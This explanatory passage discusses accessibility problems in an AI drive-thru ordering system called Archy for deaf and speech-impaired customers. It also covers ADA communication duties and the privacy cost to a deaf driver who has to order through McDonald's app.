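A drive-thru speaker is a barrier for deaf customers whether a person or an AI takes the order. Archy's screen helps them check the finished order, but it doesn't help them place it or answer questions they can't hear. Showing Archy's questions as text, with buttons for the answers, would make the drive-thru easier for them to use. The published descriptions of the test don't mention either feature.

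Replacing the employee could make ordering harder for people with speech impairments. Someone who stutters may pause in the middle of a word, and voice systems often mistake a pause for the end of a request. An employee can learn to understand a regular customer or ask them to drive to the window. Archy's overall accuracy could stay above 90 percent even if it failed nearly everyone with a severe speech impairment. These customers especially need a quick way to reach an employee, and it has to work without a clearly spoken request.

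The Americans with Disabilities Act requires restaurants to communicate effectively with disabled customers, unless this would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. It generally lets the business choose the method. A restaurant could take the order at the window, for example in writing, but its staff would need to know that a driver who doesn't respond at the speaker may be deaf.

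McDonald's customers can also order in the app and pick up the food at the drive-thru, or go inside and use a kiosk or the counter. Going inside isn't possible late at night if only the drive-thru is open, and it is harder for a customer who also has difficulty walking. The app avoids both problems, but McDonald's collects much of its data on individual customers through it. A deaf driver who wants to stay in the car may have to give the company a name, an email address and an order history, while a hearing driver can buy the same burger anonymously with cash.
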